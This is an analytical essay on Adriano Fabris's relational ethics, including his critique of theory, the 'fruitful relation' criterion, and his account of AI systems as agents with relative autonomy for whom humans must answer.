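# Adriano Fabris's relational philosophy in "RelAzione" and its application to AI ethics

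## Who Fabris is and why he wants a philosophy that acts

The Italian philosopher Adriano Fabris, a professor of moral philosophy at the University of Pisa, has built an ethics on the idea of relation. He uses "relation" (*relazione*) to mean an activity of relating, which shapes the people or things it connects. He rejects the more usual view that two finished things exist first and a link between them comes later. He thinks this means that philosophers who write about relations should use their writing to enter into one with the reader. This is why his 2016 book *RelAzione* has the subtitle *Una filosofia performativa*, "a performative philosophy".

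### Posts and books

According to the Università di Pisa's profile, *Adriano Fabris*, he also teaches communication ethics and a course on the ethics of artificial intelligence, edits the journal *Teoria*, and helps to lead a project on the legal and ethical design of trustworthy AI within FAIR, an Italian research programme. The profile also lists him as co-president of an international centre for the study of contemporary nihilism. That role is the most relevant to his philosophy, because he wants philosophy to cure nihilism.

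In *TeorEtica* (2010), Fabris argued that theory on its own cannot move anyone to act, and replaced it with relation as the first principle of ethics. In *RelAzione* (2016), he tried to write in the form that argument seemed to require. He turned to the ethics of digital technology in *Ethics of Information and Communication Technologies* (2018), and later wrote about machines that act, within the same field. In *Etica e ambiguità* (2020), he returned to the points in Greek thought where he thinks philosophy could have developed differently, and argued that things, actions and concepts are ambiguous enough to leave us a choice. Ciaramelli (2021), in *L'ambiguità come resistenza alla totalizzazione*, values that book for its positive view of ambiguity as resistance to any attempt to absorb everything into one system.

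### The spectator

Fabris briefly stated his starting problem in November 2010, at a round table on *TeorEtica* at the Sophia University Institute in Italy. *TeorEtica. Filosofia della relazione* (Coda, Gamberini and colleagues, 2011) contains his essay and comments by the theologian Paolo Gamberini and the philosopher Vincenzo Vitiello.

Fabris's thesis in the essay is that theory cannot involve anyone. He uses "involvement" (*coinvolgimento*) to mean that a relation draws a person in and gives her a motive to act, which is more than knowing that something is true. Theorists, he argues, fix a state of affairs, turn it into an object and define it as necessary, there to be contemplated. He says this mostly produces indifference towards everything and finally towards oneself.

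He explains the mechanism by comparing the philosopher to a spectator at a play. The spectator is outside the action because he stands back and judges it, and he enjoys the superiority this gives him. He is also inside it, because he identifies with the characters and may even weep for them, though he feels safe knowing that these things are happening to somebody else. Fabris thinks philosophers from Thales to Heidegger have stood before the world in this way. The comparison is sharper than the usual complaint about ivory towers because it includes the feelings theorists have about what they study, while showing that they risk nothing by having them.

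The argument behind the image is a regress. Something moves a person to theorise, and that motive lies outside her theory. If she tries to explain it with a second theory, such as a theory of human curiosity, something moves her to construct that one too, and this new motive lies outside the second theory. The same is true of every further theory, so no theory explains the motive for constructing it.

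Fabris also considers whether she could simply decide to care. On Heidegger's reading, Nietzsche made the will its own principle, a will that wills itself, and so gave modern nihilism its fullest expression. Fabris replies that we never will anything without a motive, since even a person who acts arbitrarily has at least the intention to act arbitrarily. Something has already drawn her in before she chooses, and he concludes that whatever motivates us must itself be relational.

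The regress seems sound, and part of it is familiar from Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves the will. It shows that theorists get their motive from somewhere other than their theories, but not that theorising makes people indifferent. That is a psychological claim and would need a different kind of evidence. An epidemiologist who spends ten years with tables of infant deaths may well come out of it caring more than she did. In the essay Fabris goes further and says that indifference lies at the root of everyday violence, again without support. Vitiello quotes a more careful version from *TeorEtica*, in which the detachment of theory has evil results if nothing governs it. This version is easier to believe, and it is compatible with a great deal of theory being harmless.

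### Explanation and sense

Four years later, in *Metafisica della relazione*, Fabris (2014) restated the problem as a contrast between explanation and sense (*senso*), two things we might want when we ask "why?". For Fabris, an explanation gives the causes that make something what it is. It lets us know and control the world, and deal with things and other people as instruments. Sense is a principle of orientation that enables a person to think and act, and it supplies a motive. The Italian word is useful to him because it covers meaning, direction and feeling.

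A hydrologist, to use an example that is not Fabris's, can explain how snowmelt, the gradient and a narrow bridge cause a river to flood the same village every spring. A villager can accept the whole explanation and still not know whether to rebuild her house or leave. She could learn from more hydrology how likely the next flood is, but not what the place means to her or what she owes the neighbours who are staying. The world may be orderly and explained and still leave her indifferent, and for Fabris this is where the demand for sense arises. He defines nihilism as the predominance of indifference, so he can offer sense as its antidote.

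Fabris's next step is harder to follow. Playing on the root of the word, he says that to explain is to take out the folds and lay everything on one level. What gives sense must stand on a different level from what receives it. It must "transcend" what it gives sense to while remaining in relation with it, since otherwise it could not orient anything. The question of sense therefore becomes a question of metaphysics. But a different level may not be necessary. If a neighbour asks the villager to stay, the request may be enough to make her stay, and the neighbour is no higher in the order of things than she is. If "transcend" means only that the motive comes from something other than oneself, the claim is plausible and rather modest. Fabris seems to want more. His essays of these years refer freely to the Trinity and the Incarnation, and a reader without religious belief will probably accept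 the contrast between explanation and sense more readily than the metaphysics he draws from it.

Fabris insists that sense cannot be just another object to look at, because a meaning of life that people only contemplated would not move them to act.

### Proof and persuasion

If knowing the truth does not move people to act, one old remedy is to prove it so rigorously that nobody can resist it, and another is to make it attractive. Fabris rejects both and regards them as forms of violence.

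Gamberini summarizes the case against proof in *TeorEtica*. The model is Aristotle's principle of non-contradiction, which is supposedly self-evident and compels immediate assent. But if it were so evident, nobody would need a demonstration to convince an opponent of it. The need to argue shows that the other person still has to agree, and that the principle alone does not secure his agreement. Proof takes that agreement for granted. Rhetoric does take account of the listener, but it gives the truth an appeal that is not its own. In his own essay, Fabris describes the sophist's approach as involvement without truth, in which someone imposes a particular point of view on others and nobody looks for anything they could share. Gamberini reports that Fabris's alternative to the necessity of proof and the arbitrariness of rhetoric is possibility, an appeal that the other person may take up or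 refuse.

The claim that a proof is a kind of violence is hard to accept literally, because a reader who dislikes the conclusion can deny a premise. The charge works better against people who believe they own the truth, which is how Fabris himself later puts it. In *Risposte ai miei critici*, a reply to five philosophers who had discussed *Etica e ambiguità*, Fabris (2021) recalls that philosophy in Plato's hands began as a response to an injustice, the killing of Socrates. Plato's remedy made the philosopher the guarantor of access to the truth. Someone in that position may feel called to impose the truth on others, perhaps for their own good, and so repeat the kind of injustice Plato was responding to.

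The same reply also contains a more practical argument, which does not depend on calling anything violent. We want principles that guide what people do. People who follow principles out of blind obedience will eventually want to free themselves, and the principles will stop guiding them. If people follow principles only because of rational arguments, their desires, emotions and feelings will get in the way, since these are as much a part of human life as reason is. Some people, for example, keep smoking even though they fully understand the statistics.

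### Doing what one says

Someone who says "I promise to bring the book back on Friday" makes a promise by saying the words, rather than reporting one. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin called such utterances "performative" in the 1950s. Fabris extends the word to philosophy as a whole. At the round table, he defined a performative philosophy as one that "does what it says and, through this doing, supports its own saying". A philosopher who claims that relation comes first must put a relation into effect in making the claim.

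The titles illustrate this. *RelAzione* is the Italian word for "relation" with a capital letter in the middle, which brings out *azione*, "action". The two words have different Latin roots, so the pun depends only on spelling. The capital in *TeorEtica* brings out *etica*, "ethics", in *teoretica*, the name of theoretical philosophy. Vitiello reads this second pun as the sign of a circle in which ethics gives theory its motive and theory, by reflecting on that motive, stops it from being a brute fact.

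For Fabris, writing a book is already a way of acting, because speaking and writing put people in relation with those who listen and read. He therefore puts his principle into practice as he states it. But the same is true of every book, including a logic textbook. Fabris's answer depends on a distinction between two Italian words that both come close to "adherence". *Aderenza* is mere conformity to a principle, while *adesione* is a commitment that a person chooses after stepping back far enough to choose it. We are all in relations whether we like it or not, but the philosopher knows this, wants it and carries it further, ideally into relations that give rise to others. So a performative text differs from an ordinary one in the stance of its writer. This answer is coherent, but it makes the difference hard to see from the page.

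It also explains why he describes the philosopher as a witness. He argues that reason is meant to hold for everybody, but a person's motive for applying it to her own situation is personal, and she has to act on it in the first person. A witness likewise asserts something in public, perhaps before people who will judge her, with only herself to offer as a guarantee. She risks what she is as well as what she has. Fabris writes that a witness speaks of herself only in order to speak of something else, and that by saying "I" she gives up the claim to control the relations that run through her. Truth then becomes a kind of coherence, in the ethical sense of being faithful to what one has said. He allows that anybody can take up this attitude, but thinks philosophers do so deliberately and ought to set an example.

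One worry is that fanatics also stake themselves on what they say, and some are entirely faithful to it. Sincerity may give me a reason to listen to a witness, but it gives me little reason to believe her, and Fabris defines the role in a way that rules out independent confirmation. He needs another test to tell good testimony from bad, and he looks for it in the effects of the relation that the witness starts.

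Vitiello raises a deeper difficulty, which is what motivates the choice to remain faithful to relation in the first place. If faithfulness is already at work in the person who chooses, then she never chose it, and the whole structure rests on a decision without a motive. The regress Fabris described therefore also affects his own remedy. Vitiello takes this to mark the limit of what we can know about ourselves, not to refute Fabris. In a 2021 reply to a different critic, Fabris came close to accepting the circle. He compares theory and ethics to handholds that a free climber uses to go up but can't rest on for long. He says we have good reasons to act relationally, but they do not move us until we choose to act that way. That may be right, but it means that involvement, which was supposed to fill the gap between knowing and acting, needs a choice to complete it.

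### Diodato's objection

Fabris asks for a match between form and content in philosophy, and Roberto Diodato has applied that standard to Fabris's own prose. In *Per avviare un dialogo*, Diodato (2021) discusses the link between the theoretical and practical sides of philosophy in *Etica e ambiguità*. One of his objections, as Fabris restates it, is that the book's language is inadequate to its subject, because Fabris uses the language of theory to oppose the dominance of theory.

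Fabris concedes that Diodato is "certainly right" and that the book inevitably contains a theory of ambiguity. He adds that he intended this. He wanted to return to the questions of the ancients and find other answers, and to argue with Greek philosophers he had to argue on their terms. He had tried the performative form in his earlier book, *RelAzione*, but he describes even that as only an attempt, with all its risks and limits.

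The concession is gracious, but it weakens his thesis. If theoretical language breeds indifference, *Etica e ambiguità* should have left its readers indifferent, yet five of them cared enough to write replies. Fabris can say that they were already involved, as colleagues and friends, but even then a theoretical text did not make them indifferent, and his 2010 thesis starts to look too strong. The climber's version, in which theory and ethics support each other, fits the case much better.

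Fabris suggests that a less theoretical form of philosophy could work through images. He agrees with Diodato that they are a fundamental way of drawing people into new relations, and he names Plato as the master of using them. At the end of the *Phaedrus*, Plato criticises writing through a myth in a written dialogue. Fabris's own attempt in the reply is more modest. He groups his answers by theme, so that the critics' points bear on one another, and offers the result as an example of discussing relation in a relational way.

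## How the quality of a relation becomes the test of good action

For Fabris, a good relation is one that gives rise to further relations. He bases this test on the claim that relation comes before the things it connects and that a self consists of its relations. Relations can spread or close in on themselves, so people have to choose between the two, and Fabris thinks they choose well when they let relations spread.

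### Relation before its terms

In the round table published by Coda and colleagues, Gamberini uses letters to explain the first step of Fabris's argument. When *a* stands in a relation R to *b*, Fabris starts with the whole, "a R b". The two terms differ, but neither exists without the other, and neither comes first. Fabris applies this to everything that exists, and writes in *TeorEtica* that "being is relation".

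The example of a mother and her child shows only that the two roles depend on each other, since the woman may have lived for thirty years before she became a mother. Fabris needs the stronger claim that the woman herself consists of relations. This is plausible for people, who get their language, names and many of their habits from others, but harder to believe of a pebble. In his 2021 reply to his critics, Fabris appeals to contemporary physics, without naming a result, and to the climatic, geopolitical and social emergencies that follow when people ignore how things are connected. The emergencies show that things affect one another, but someone who takes separate things as basic can accept that too.

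Fabris wants relation to preserve the differences between its terms. In his 2014 essay, he writes that a relation brings their difference to maturity without turning it into an opposition that excludes. Chiurco (2021), in *L'esistere preso sul serio*, objected that Plato already had a deeply relational idea of being, because he broke with Parmenides and allowed difference into being itself. Fabris agrees and finds some support for his own view in the objection. He answers that if nobody can say where identity ends and difference begins, we should start from the relation between them.

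The self, too, takes shape by relating. Vitiello calls the "I" a "relation of relations", meaning that it does not exist before its relations. Someone who emigrates, learns a new language and falls out with her brother becomes a somewhat different person.

Fabris sees a danger in the idea that relation spreads by its own power. Relation would then begin to resemble Hegel's absolute truth, which absorbs everything that differs from it, and would be one more brute fact with no ethical motive. According to Vitiello, Fabris answers that a relation can also shrink until it denies itself, so it needs a decision from the person involved in it. For Fabris, ethics begins with each person's choice whether to be faithful to the relations that make us what we are.

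### The fruitful relation

At the round table, Fabris said that a relation is ethical when it is *feconda di altre relazioni*, "fruitful of other relations", which are potentially infinite. He repeated this formula in 2014. Such a relation can be called generative. A teacher who shows a girl how to read enables her to write to a cousin, follow the news and one day teach somebody else. A tutor who makes himself indispensable to her also has a relation with her, but it doesn't lead to other relations.

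Gamberini derives the formula from two medieval maxims. The first is that being and goodness coincide, so whatever exists is good insofar as it exists. The second is that the good spreads itself (*bonum diffusivum sui*). If being is relation, then the good is also relation, and a good relation will spread by generating others. A reader who doubts either maxim needs another reason to accept the conclusion.

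Fabris then revises the idea of the universal. Philosophers have usually taken the universal to be something fixed that holds everywhere and that people apply to particular cases. He replaces it with the universalisable, which one person proposes from a particular standpoint but everyone can share, and which people make universal by sharing it.

Flavia Monceri, another critic he answered in 2021, doubts that anybody can do this innocently. She holds that every activity is an exercise of power, and that Western thinkers have always imposed their universals by violence. Fabris replies that a philosopher can propose something without imposing it. If everything were power, he adds, Monceri would have no grounds for complaint against those who use it, and the minorities she cares about could only lose. He compares the philosopher to a translator, who tries to connect ways of thinking and living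 that may have no common measure, and who sometimes fails. This is a fair answer to her general thesis, but it helps less when one side is in no position to refuse a proposal, as when a bankrupt state receives one from its only lender.

### Kant and a lie

Fabris says in *TeorEtica* that his criterion "works in the same way as the Kantian imperative". Kant's categorical imperative is to act only on a rule that could be a law for everyone. Both philosophers offer a general test for actions rather than a list of duties, and in both cases the test is whether something can extend to everybody.

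Gamberini counts lies among the things that damage communication and so destroy relations. Suppose a man tells his sister that their father's scan was clear because he does not want to spoil her holiday. She finds out a month later. The next time he phones to say that the doctors are pleased, she cannot rely on what he says and rings the ward herself. She also begins to doubt her aunt, who backed him up. Kant would have rejected the brother's rule even if she had never found out. If everyone gave false reassurance whenever the truth hurt, nobody would believe reassurances, and he could not deceive anyone with them. Fabris would look at what the lie does to this family, where it has damaged the sister's relation with her brother and made it harder for her to trust other relatives.

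Kant condemns the lie even if the sister never finds out. Fabris's verdict is less obvious in that case, since the family may go on as warmly as before. Gamberini's wording helps a little, because he calls an action good if it is *capable* of generating new relations and makes communication possible. To protect his lie, the brother has to keep his sister away from the consultant and ask his aunt to watch her words, so he closes off relations even while the lie succeeds. This explains well why serious lies damage relations, but it gives little reason to condemn a guest who praises a bad soup. Fabris can probably also avoid Kant's notorious conclusion that we may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding, because the murder would end every relation the victim has.

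### Form and content

Gamberini asks whether Fabris has told us what is good, or only what form good actions take. He answers on Fabris's behalf that the formula is formal, as Kant's is, and that people supply its content through the concrete relations that already involve them. He concludes that no action is good or bad in itself. Fabris has a reason not to list good actions in advance, because the list would be a theory that people then had to apply, which would reopen the gap between theory and action.

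In 2014, however, Fabris went further, writing that his definition establishes what is ethical "in the most precise way, at the level of contents". That seems too strong. A hospice volunteer with one free evening might have to choose between sitting with a dying man who has no family and hosting a supper for a dozen bereaved people. The supper will almost certainly lead to more relations, since the man will die within days. Many people would still say that she should sit with him, but they couldn't justify that with Fabris's formula. He could reply that the quality of her hour with the man matters more than what comes of it, but then he would be judging the case by something other than fruitfulness. Fabris needs a second principle, similar to Kant's formula that forbids us to treat people merely as means.

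Vitiello finds part of an answer in the book. Fabris holds that we must not only do good but do it well, which takes prudence and skill. He also holds each person responsible for every relation she could become involved in, as well as those she has now. Vitiello asks whether I *am* responsible in this way or only *feel* so, since I cannot be certain that even the feeling comes from me. The volunteer's difficulty is more practical, because the wider responsibility gives her more claims to weigh and she still has no standard for weighing them.

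### Whoever denies it does it

Fabris wants relation to be a principle that nobody can escape but that people must still choose. In the chapter "Relation as principle" of *Etica e ambiguità*, he looks for support in an argument of Aristotle's.

Aristotle defended the principle of non-contradiction by *elenchos*, or refutation. Suppose an opponent says that the principle is false. To mean anything by this, he has to mean that it is false and not also true, so he relies on the principle in denying it. Aristotle says that an opponent who keeps silent is like a plant, and there is nobody to refute.

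Ciaramelli explains that Fabris widens this argument into a "relational device" and arrives at what he calls the "elenchos of freedom". In Fabris's 2021 version, a person who denies that action is possible acts by denying it. He could have decided not to deny it, so he is exercising the possibility he rejects. Vitiello reports a parallel argument that anyone who refuses relation takes up a relation by refusing.

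The argument succeeds against somebody who says that nobody ever does anything, but it is weaker as a defence of freedom. A determinist agrees that people act, but believes that earlier causes fix what they do, and she can add that they also fixed her saying so. She may be mistaken, but she has not contradicted herself, and she disputes the very claim that she could have decided otherwise. Ciaramelli reads the argument more modestly, treating freedom as a condition of human action that we cannot remove rather than as a theoretical premise. If this means that we cannot decide what to do without treating more than one course as open to us, it is hard to deny, but it falls well short of refuting determinism.

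Chiurco objects that only one kind of acting, thinking, has the self-refuting structure. Fabris takes Chiurco's reason to be that thinking can think about itself as it happens. Fabris replies that every action is directed at something else and also turns back on the agent, even when the agent has no theoretical awareness of this. He says we miss this because we think of action as producing effects, when it is first of all a way of relating. On this view, an agent can contradict himself simply by acting.

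Chiurco seems to be right. To contradict myself I have to affirm and deny the same thing, and a man who kicks a ball does neither. In each of Fabris's cases somebody is denying something, in words or in thought. A better case for Fabris might be a son who moves abroad to be rid of his father and then arranges his jobs, holidays and phone numbers so as to avoid him. The father still shapes the son's life, so the son has defeated his own purpose, but he hasn't contradicted himself. Another son might also move abroad and forget his father.

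### From links to motives

Chiurco also distinguishes a link (*nesso*) in being from an ethical relation. The moon and the tides are linked, for example, but neither acts well or badly. Links make ethical relations possible, but Chiurco objects that Fabris uses one notion of relation for both.

Fabris says that the distinction matches what he was trying to say, but he had not always put it so clearly. In *Etica e relazione in Carmelo Vigna*, on the Italian philosopher, Fabris (2017) wrote that the ontology of relation, an account of being as relational, is "ethical in itself", just after allowing that relations may or may not be good. In 2021 he states outright that the relational structure of reality is not enough to make us act relationally. He and Chiurco still disagree about the source of value. Chiurco thinks that being has value in itself because it prevails over nothingness. Fabris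 thinks that the structure of being counts ethically only when we choose to act in keeping with it, because people sooner or later rebel against anything that being imposes on them.

This protects him from the objection that he derives duties from facts. But it also means he can't use the derivation from the medieval maxims, since a relation is no longer good merely because it shares in being and spreads.

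Vitiello asks what would move anyone to be faithful to relation. He gives the example of Socrates, who follows whichever reason seems best to him when he reflects. Socrates can do so only because reason is already at work in him, which he did not choose. Reason is not always at work in us, and we feel responsible for its absence too, though Vitiello thinks nobody can say whether we are. He suggests that the motive may begin in a command that the self recognises but did not issue, such as "You shall not kill" or Kant's "Act", both of which address a "you".

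Fabris admits that good reasons alone do not make us act. A fisherman who knows that he is emptying the bay of fish has a good reason to stop, but he may keep fishing anyway. Vitiello's command would at least explain why he feels guilty about it.

### When evil spreads

In the same reply to Chiurco, Fabris concedes that evil, too, is *diffusivum sui* (it spreads itself), and mentions this as evidence that we have a choice. The concession weakens his position more than he acknowledges, because if bad relations also spread, we cannot tell that a relation is good from the fact that it spreads.

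In some cults, every member recruits two more, and the members find each other jobs, marry within the group and open branches abroad. Such a cult generates relations faster than almost any chess club. A criminal network also generates relations when it cultivates builders, hauliers and councillors. A cult that recruited fast enough would pass a test based on the number of relations even though it cut its members off from their families and old friends, which Fabris might object lowers the total.

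Fabris has better criteria for judging relations than their number. Gamberini reports that a relation proves true when it opens towards the other person and promotes that person's identity. Fabris likewise requires that the terms of a relation keep their difference without excluding each other. A cult that gives its recruits new names and identical opinions fails this condition. A protection racket fails the test of universalisability because its benefits depend on some people paying, so not everyone can share in them. A cult that hopes to convert all of humanity might pass that test, but not if it punishes people who leave, since Fabris wants an appeal that others remain free to refuse.

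Together, these conditions rule out both cases. They are a much more convincing test than growth, and they leave little need for it. Two widowers might play chess every Thursday and never introduce each other to anyone. They respect each other and are free to stop. Their relation leads to no others, yet it is surely a good one. Fabris could call it potentially fruitful, but so is almost any relation. Good relations often lead to others, but that does not seem to be what makes them good. In these essays Fabris does not rank his conditions, and they can conflict. A mother who forbids her fifteen-year-old to visit a group where he feels at home may be protecting his identity, but she is overriding his choice.

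### Christian sources

Fabris openly acknowledges the Christian background of his confidence that the good spreads. In the Vigna essay he describes his training at Pisa in the "Christian spiritualism" of Armando Carlini, which he places closer to Augustine than to Aquinas. In the doctrine of the Trinity, Father, Son and Spirit are each what they are through their relations to one another, so the relation does not come after the things it relates. Fabris compares the way a universal relation reaches every particular thing to the action of the Spirit within the Trinity.

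Fabris bases his account of the universal on the incarnation. In Christian belief the divine Logos becomes one particular man, and Fabris writes in *TeorEtica* that the absolute thus becomes relative while remaining absolute. He argues that a particular standpoint can become universalisable only because the universal is already present in it. He uses creation in a similar way in his reply to Giacomo Samek Lodovici, another of the 2021 critics. On this account, God takes a gratuitous interest in bringing something out of nothing, and what he has made then calls for care. In *Metafisica ed etica della relazione*, Fabris (2018) places these ideas in a longer history, treating mediation as the main problem of metaphysics and tracing it through Plato, Aristotle and early Christian thought.

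The priority of relation does not depend on any of this. Enzo Paci, who founded the journal *aut aut* in 1951 and later turned to Marxism, held that "there are only relations". In *Su alcuni aspetti del relazionismo di Enzo Paci*, Fabris (2021) traces this view to Plato's *Parmenides*, existentialism, phenomenology and the science of Paci's day. Paci found sense in the direction in which things move, not in anything that transcends them. His standard of value favours relations that are vital, organic and healthy. The standard is vague, and "organic" is a risky word for anyone worried about cults, where the whole flourishes at the expense of its members. But Paci also insisted that we never know all the relations involved, so we must always be ready to revise our choices.

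Paci differs from Fabris most on whether relations wear out. Paci linked relation to the second law of thermodynamics and thought that whatever exists in time is used up, even as it gives rise to new life. An evening spent with one friend, for example, can't be spent with another. In Christian thought, the good spreads without running out, and Fabris relies on something like this when he says that relations can extend potentially to infinity. A reader without that belief can still accept that relation comes first and that a good relation respects the other person's identity. But she has less reason to expect good relations to multiply without limit, and she still has to choose how to divide her time among people.

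## What kind of agents machines are and who answers for them

Fabris counts some machines as agents because they start actions and produce results that nobody foresaw. He also holds that they cannot answer for those actions because they cannot question the principles they act on, so people have to answer in their place. His argument starts from a distinction between tools and systems.

### Tools and systems

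At the start of Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an ape discovers that a bone makes a good club and throws it into the air, and the film cuts to a spacecraft. *Recensione a "Etica per le tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione"* (Fossa, 2019), a review of Fabris's 2018 book on digital technology, reports that Fabris accepts the ape's bone as an image of tool use but rejects the continuity the cut suggests between the bone and the spacecraft.

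The bone is what Fabris calls technique (*tecnica*). It extends what the ape can already do, and it lies on the ground until someone picks it up. Technology (*tecnologia*) begins when people organise several techniques into a system with a single purpose. Fossa's examples are the mechanical clock, the factory run on timed, repetitive tasks, and the self-driving car. The more efficient such a system becomes, the less it needs people to intervene or supervise. AI systems also use the data they gather to improve how they work.

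Fabris (2021), in *Ethics and ICTs beyond Analytic and Continental Philosophy*, calls this difference "categorical", but the examples seem to differ by degree. A net left in the water catches fish while the fisherman sleeps, whereas an old clock stops if nobody winds it. Fabris could drop the sharp distinction without much loss, because his later argument only needs some systems to run largely without us.

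People's role changes too. Someone with a printed road map decides what to look up, whereas a driver with a navigation app follows a route that changes when other drivers' phones slow down ahead, and her own phone's position helps reroute drivers behind her. In his April 2021 talk *Per un'ecologia degli ambienti digitali*, Fabris describes the general shift as one from action strengthened by a tool to interaction with a system. He adds that human action becomes more powerless as technology becomes more powerful. The driver may not feel powerless if the app gets her home early, but she probably couldn't explain why she took that route.

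### Full and relative autonomy

The app is still not autonomous in the way its user is. In Fossa's account of the 2018 book, an agent has full autonomy if it can define criteria, norms, values and meanings and act accordingly. It has relative autonomy if it can fit its behaviour to criteria, norms and values that are already in place. Robots have relative autonomy. However independently they run, their values come from the people who imagined, designed and built them, whether or not those people chose them deliberately.

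In his 2021 lecture slides, *Problemi etici nell'uso delle ICTs*, Fabris makes the same point with two similar Italian verbs. Many devices can *autoregolare* their processes, or adjust them as they "learn" from their surroundings, but they cannot *autoregolamentare* them, or set the rules for them. He adds that following a procedure is not the same as choosing to follow it. A chess program that improves by playing against itself changes how it plays but still plays to win, whereas a girl who is good at chess may decide to let her little brother win.

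Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) draw a parallel distinction in robotics, arguing that people use "autonomy" descriptively for technical systems and normatively for human life and societies. If they are right, relative autonomy differs in kind from full autonomy, and a machine could gain a great deal of it without coming any closer to setting its own values. Fabris's two adjectives, however, suggest a single scale, and he sometimes reasons as if there were one.

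Agostini-Marchese (2018), in *L'éthique à l'épreuve du numérique*, objects to the division itself because he thinks Fabris presupposes an absolute difference between human and machine and ranks the human higher. In the 2018 book, Fabris separates interaction, in which two things affect each other but keep their own structure, from integration, in which one cannot function without the other. Fabris concedes that in cases of integration the distinction between human and machine is hard, perhaps impossible, to maintain. According to Agostini-Marchese, he still falls back on the old opposition.

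This objection is awkward for a philosopher who holds that relation comes before its terms, but the distinction between kinds of autonomy can survive it. A diabetic woman may depend on a pump that measures her blood sugar and adjusts her insulin, and the pump has no function without her body. The two are integrated by any definition. She can still decide with her doctor to accept a higher blood sugar target because she is afraid of fainting at work, and the pump will then keep to it.

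### Why a machine counts as an agent

In *Ripensare l'agente morale*, Fabris (2022) treats systems with relative autonomy as moral agents. He argues that we can no longer regard AI devices as mere instruments of an action that ultimately belongs to a human being, because they have some capacity for initiative of their own. He takes the phrase "artificial moral agents" from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's 2009 book *Moral Machines* and uses it for artificial systems that act with some autonomy and whose actions we can morally assess.

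He supports this by comparing machines with two older sources of surprise. Natural events were always unpredictable, so people developed science and technology to predict and control them. Animals act spontaneously, and people bred and trained them on the assumption that an animal cannot detach itself from its instincts. If a dog holds back from chasing a hare, it is usually because another instinct is stronger. An AI system has a program instead of instincts, and it can adapt that program to its surroundings. Fabris thinks it can also make "choices" (the quotation marks are his) about the situations it meets. He describes such action as goal-directed but unintentional, and as unconscious in most of the traditional senses.

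Fabris can speak of action without intention because he thinks of acting as a way of relating. In the April 2021 talk he says that action has the same relational structure whether a human being or an artificial entity performs it, and that ethics should therefore focus on this structure and not on the nature of the agent. This allows him to include machines in ethics without claiming that they have minds.

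The criterion of relation is also too broad. A river that floods a village is related to the village, but nobody assesses the river morally. Adding unpredictability as a criterion doesn't help, since the weather is unpredictable too. The argument therefore depends on initiative and choice, and here the comparison with animals seems weak. A sheepdog that works out a new way round a blocked gate shows at least as much initiative as a delivery robot that does the same. It is hard to see why the robot's action would call for a new branch of ethics when the dog's never did.

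### What the two traditions miss

Fabris thinks moral philosophers are poorly prepared for artificial agents, and he blames the way they divide themselves into "continental" and "analytic". He points out that this is a strange division, since one word refers to a place and the other to a method.

Continental philosophers approach a problem by interpreting the history of thought about it. The doctrines they inherit center on human beings, so a philosopher who studies them as a philologist would tends to overlook what is specific to programs and machines. Analytic philosophers work with logic, shared procedures of argument, examples and counterexamples. Fabris objects that they try to fit machines into categories that philosophers developed for people.

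He illustrates this with the two best-known types of moral theory. Consequentialists judge actions by their effects. A device can calculate effects more widely and precisely than a person, but it cannot anticipate every case in which a principle of achieving the good will apply. He mentions the Moral Machine website, which presents dilemmas for self-driving cars, as an attempt to do this. Deontologists judge actions by whether they conform to duty. A device can obey rules as if they were commands, but since it cannot change them by itself, it does not determine itself in relation to them.

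Fabris worries more about a temptation he finds in analytic philosophy to redescribe human action so that it fits the machine. A social worker deciding whether a child is safe at home may fill in a scored checklist, but she may also notice that the child stops talking when his stepfather comes in. A philosopher who describes her judgement as carrying out the checklist treats it as automatic and leaves her no autonomy for ethics to study.

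That warning is good, but the division behind it is rather crude. Wallach and Allen, who work broadly in the analytic manner, were writing about artificial moral agents thirteen years before Fabris's paper. People cannot anticipate every case either, so this problem is hardly specific to machines that follow consequentialist principles. Fabris makes an exception for virtue ethics, the study of good character, which he says philosophers are already adapting to technology. A year earlier, he had listed it among the approaches that are hard to fit to the new situation.

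### Standing in

Fabris calls his proposal an *etica della supplenza*, an ethics of standing in. Italians use *supplenza* for the work of a substitute teacher, who takes a class because the regular teacher cannot.

Fabris's argument depends on what he calls *retroazione*, or feedback, an agent's ability to act back on the criteria and principles that guide its actions. A machine can correct itself and in that way "learn", but a human being can critically reject the whole scenario she was acting in and move to a different one. To be responsible, an agent must be able to relate in this way to the principles it must answer to. Machines cannot, so we cannot ascribe any precise responsibility to them. Only people can take on responsibility, and Fabris thinks they have a duty to do so for everything, natural or artificial, that cannot do so for itself.

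Suppose a regional ambulance service hands its dispatching over to a system that learns to reduce the average response time. Over one winter the system stations more vehicles near the city, where most of the calls come from, and the average falls. A farmer in a mountain valley has a heart attack and dies after waiting fifty minutes. Nobody ordered the ambulances out of the valley or chose which one to send him.

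The system can correct itself up to a point. If slow responses in the valley raise the average response time enough, it will move a vehicle back. But its task is to reduce that average, and it cannot consider whether people in the valley have as strong a claim to help as people in the city. The region's health officials can, and they could abandon the average as the target and promise everyone an ambulance within twenty minutes, even if responses in the city became slower. On Fabris's view, their ability to make that choice is why people must answer for the farmer's death even though none of them directly caused it.

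He is surely right that "the system did it" is no answer to give the farmer's widow. But the paper assigns responsibility to "the human being" and to "us", and the widow needs to know which people are responsible. Fossa reports that in the 2018 book Fabris concentrated on developers and programmers, while accepting that users matter too. More recently, Fabris and the computer scientist Vincenzo Ambriola published a book of dialogues on AI. The Pirelli Foundation's *Artificial intelligence, ethics alongside technology* quotes their conclusion that mechanisms of accountability need clarifying, with the training phase kept separate from the operational phase. That separation would help here, because whoever made the average the goal would answer for the training, and whoever saw the winter's figures and left the system running would answer for the operation.

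When we divide the case up like this, though, very little of it involves standing in. The official who chose the average and the manager who ignored the figures each answer for their own choices, not in someone else's place. Standing in covers only the harm left over after everyone has answered for their own part. There may be some if, for instance, the system learned a pattern that no reasonable test would have revealed. But it would be a mistake to start with that harm, because the official might welcome the chance to share his responsibility with the rest of humanity.

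The argument also has a gap. Even if a machine cannot answer for what it does, it does not follow that somebody else must. Nobody answers for a landslide on an empty mountain, for example. Fabris needs the further premise that people should take care of the relations they are part of, which he asks everyone to choose to do in his general ethics.

### Responsibility without control

In his short essay *Etica delle macchine*, Fabris calls responsibility the key problem of action in the technological age and says that machines often escape our control. In the 2022 paper he goes further, saying that people can no longer control the actions of such systems or regain that control. Yet he holds people responsible for those actions, although most of us think that a person is responsible only for things she can do something about.

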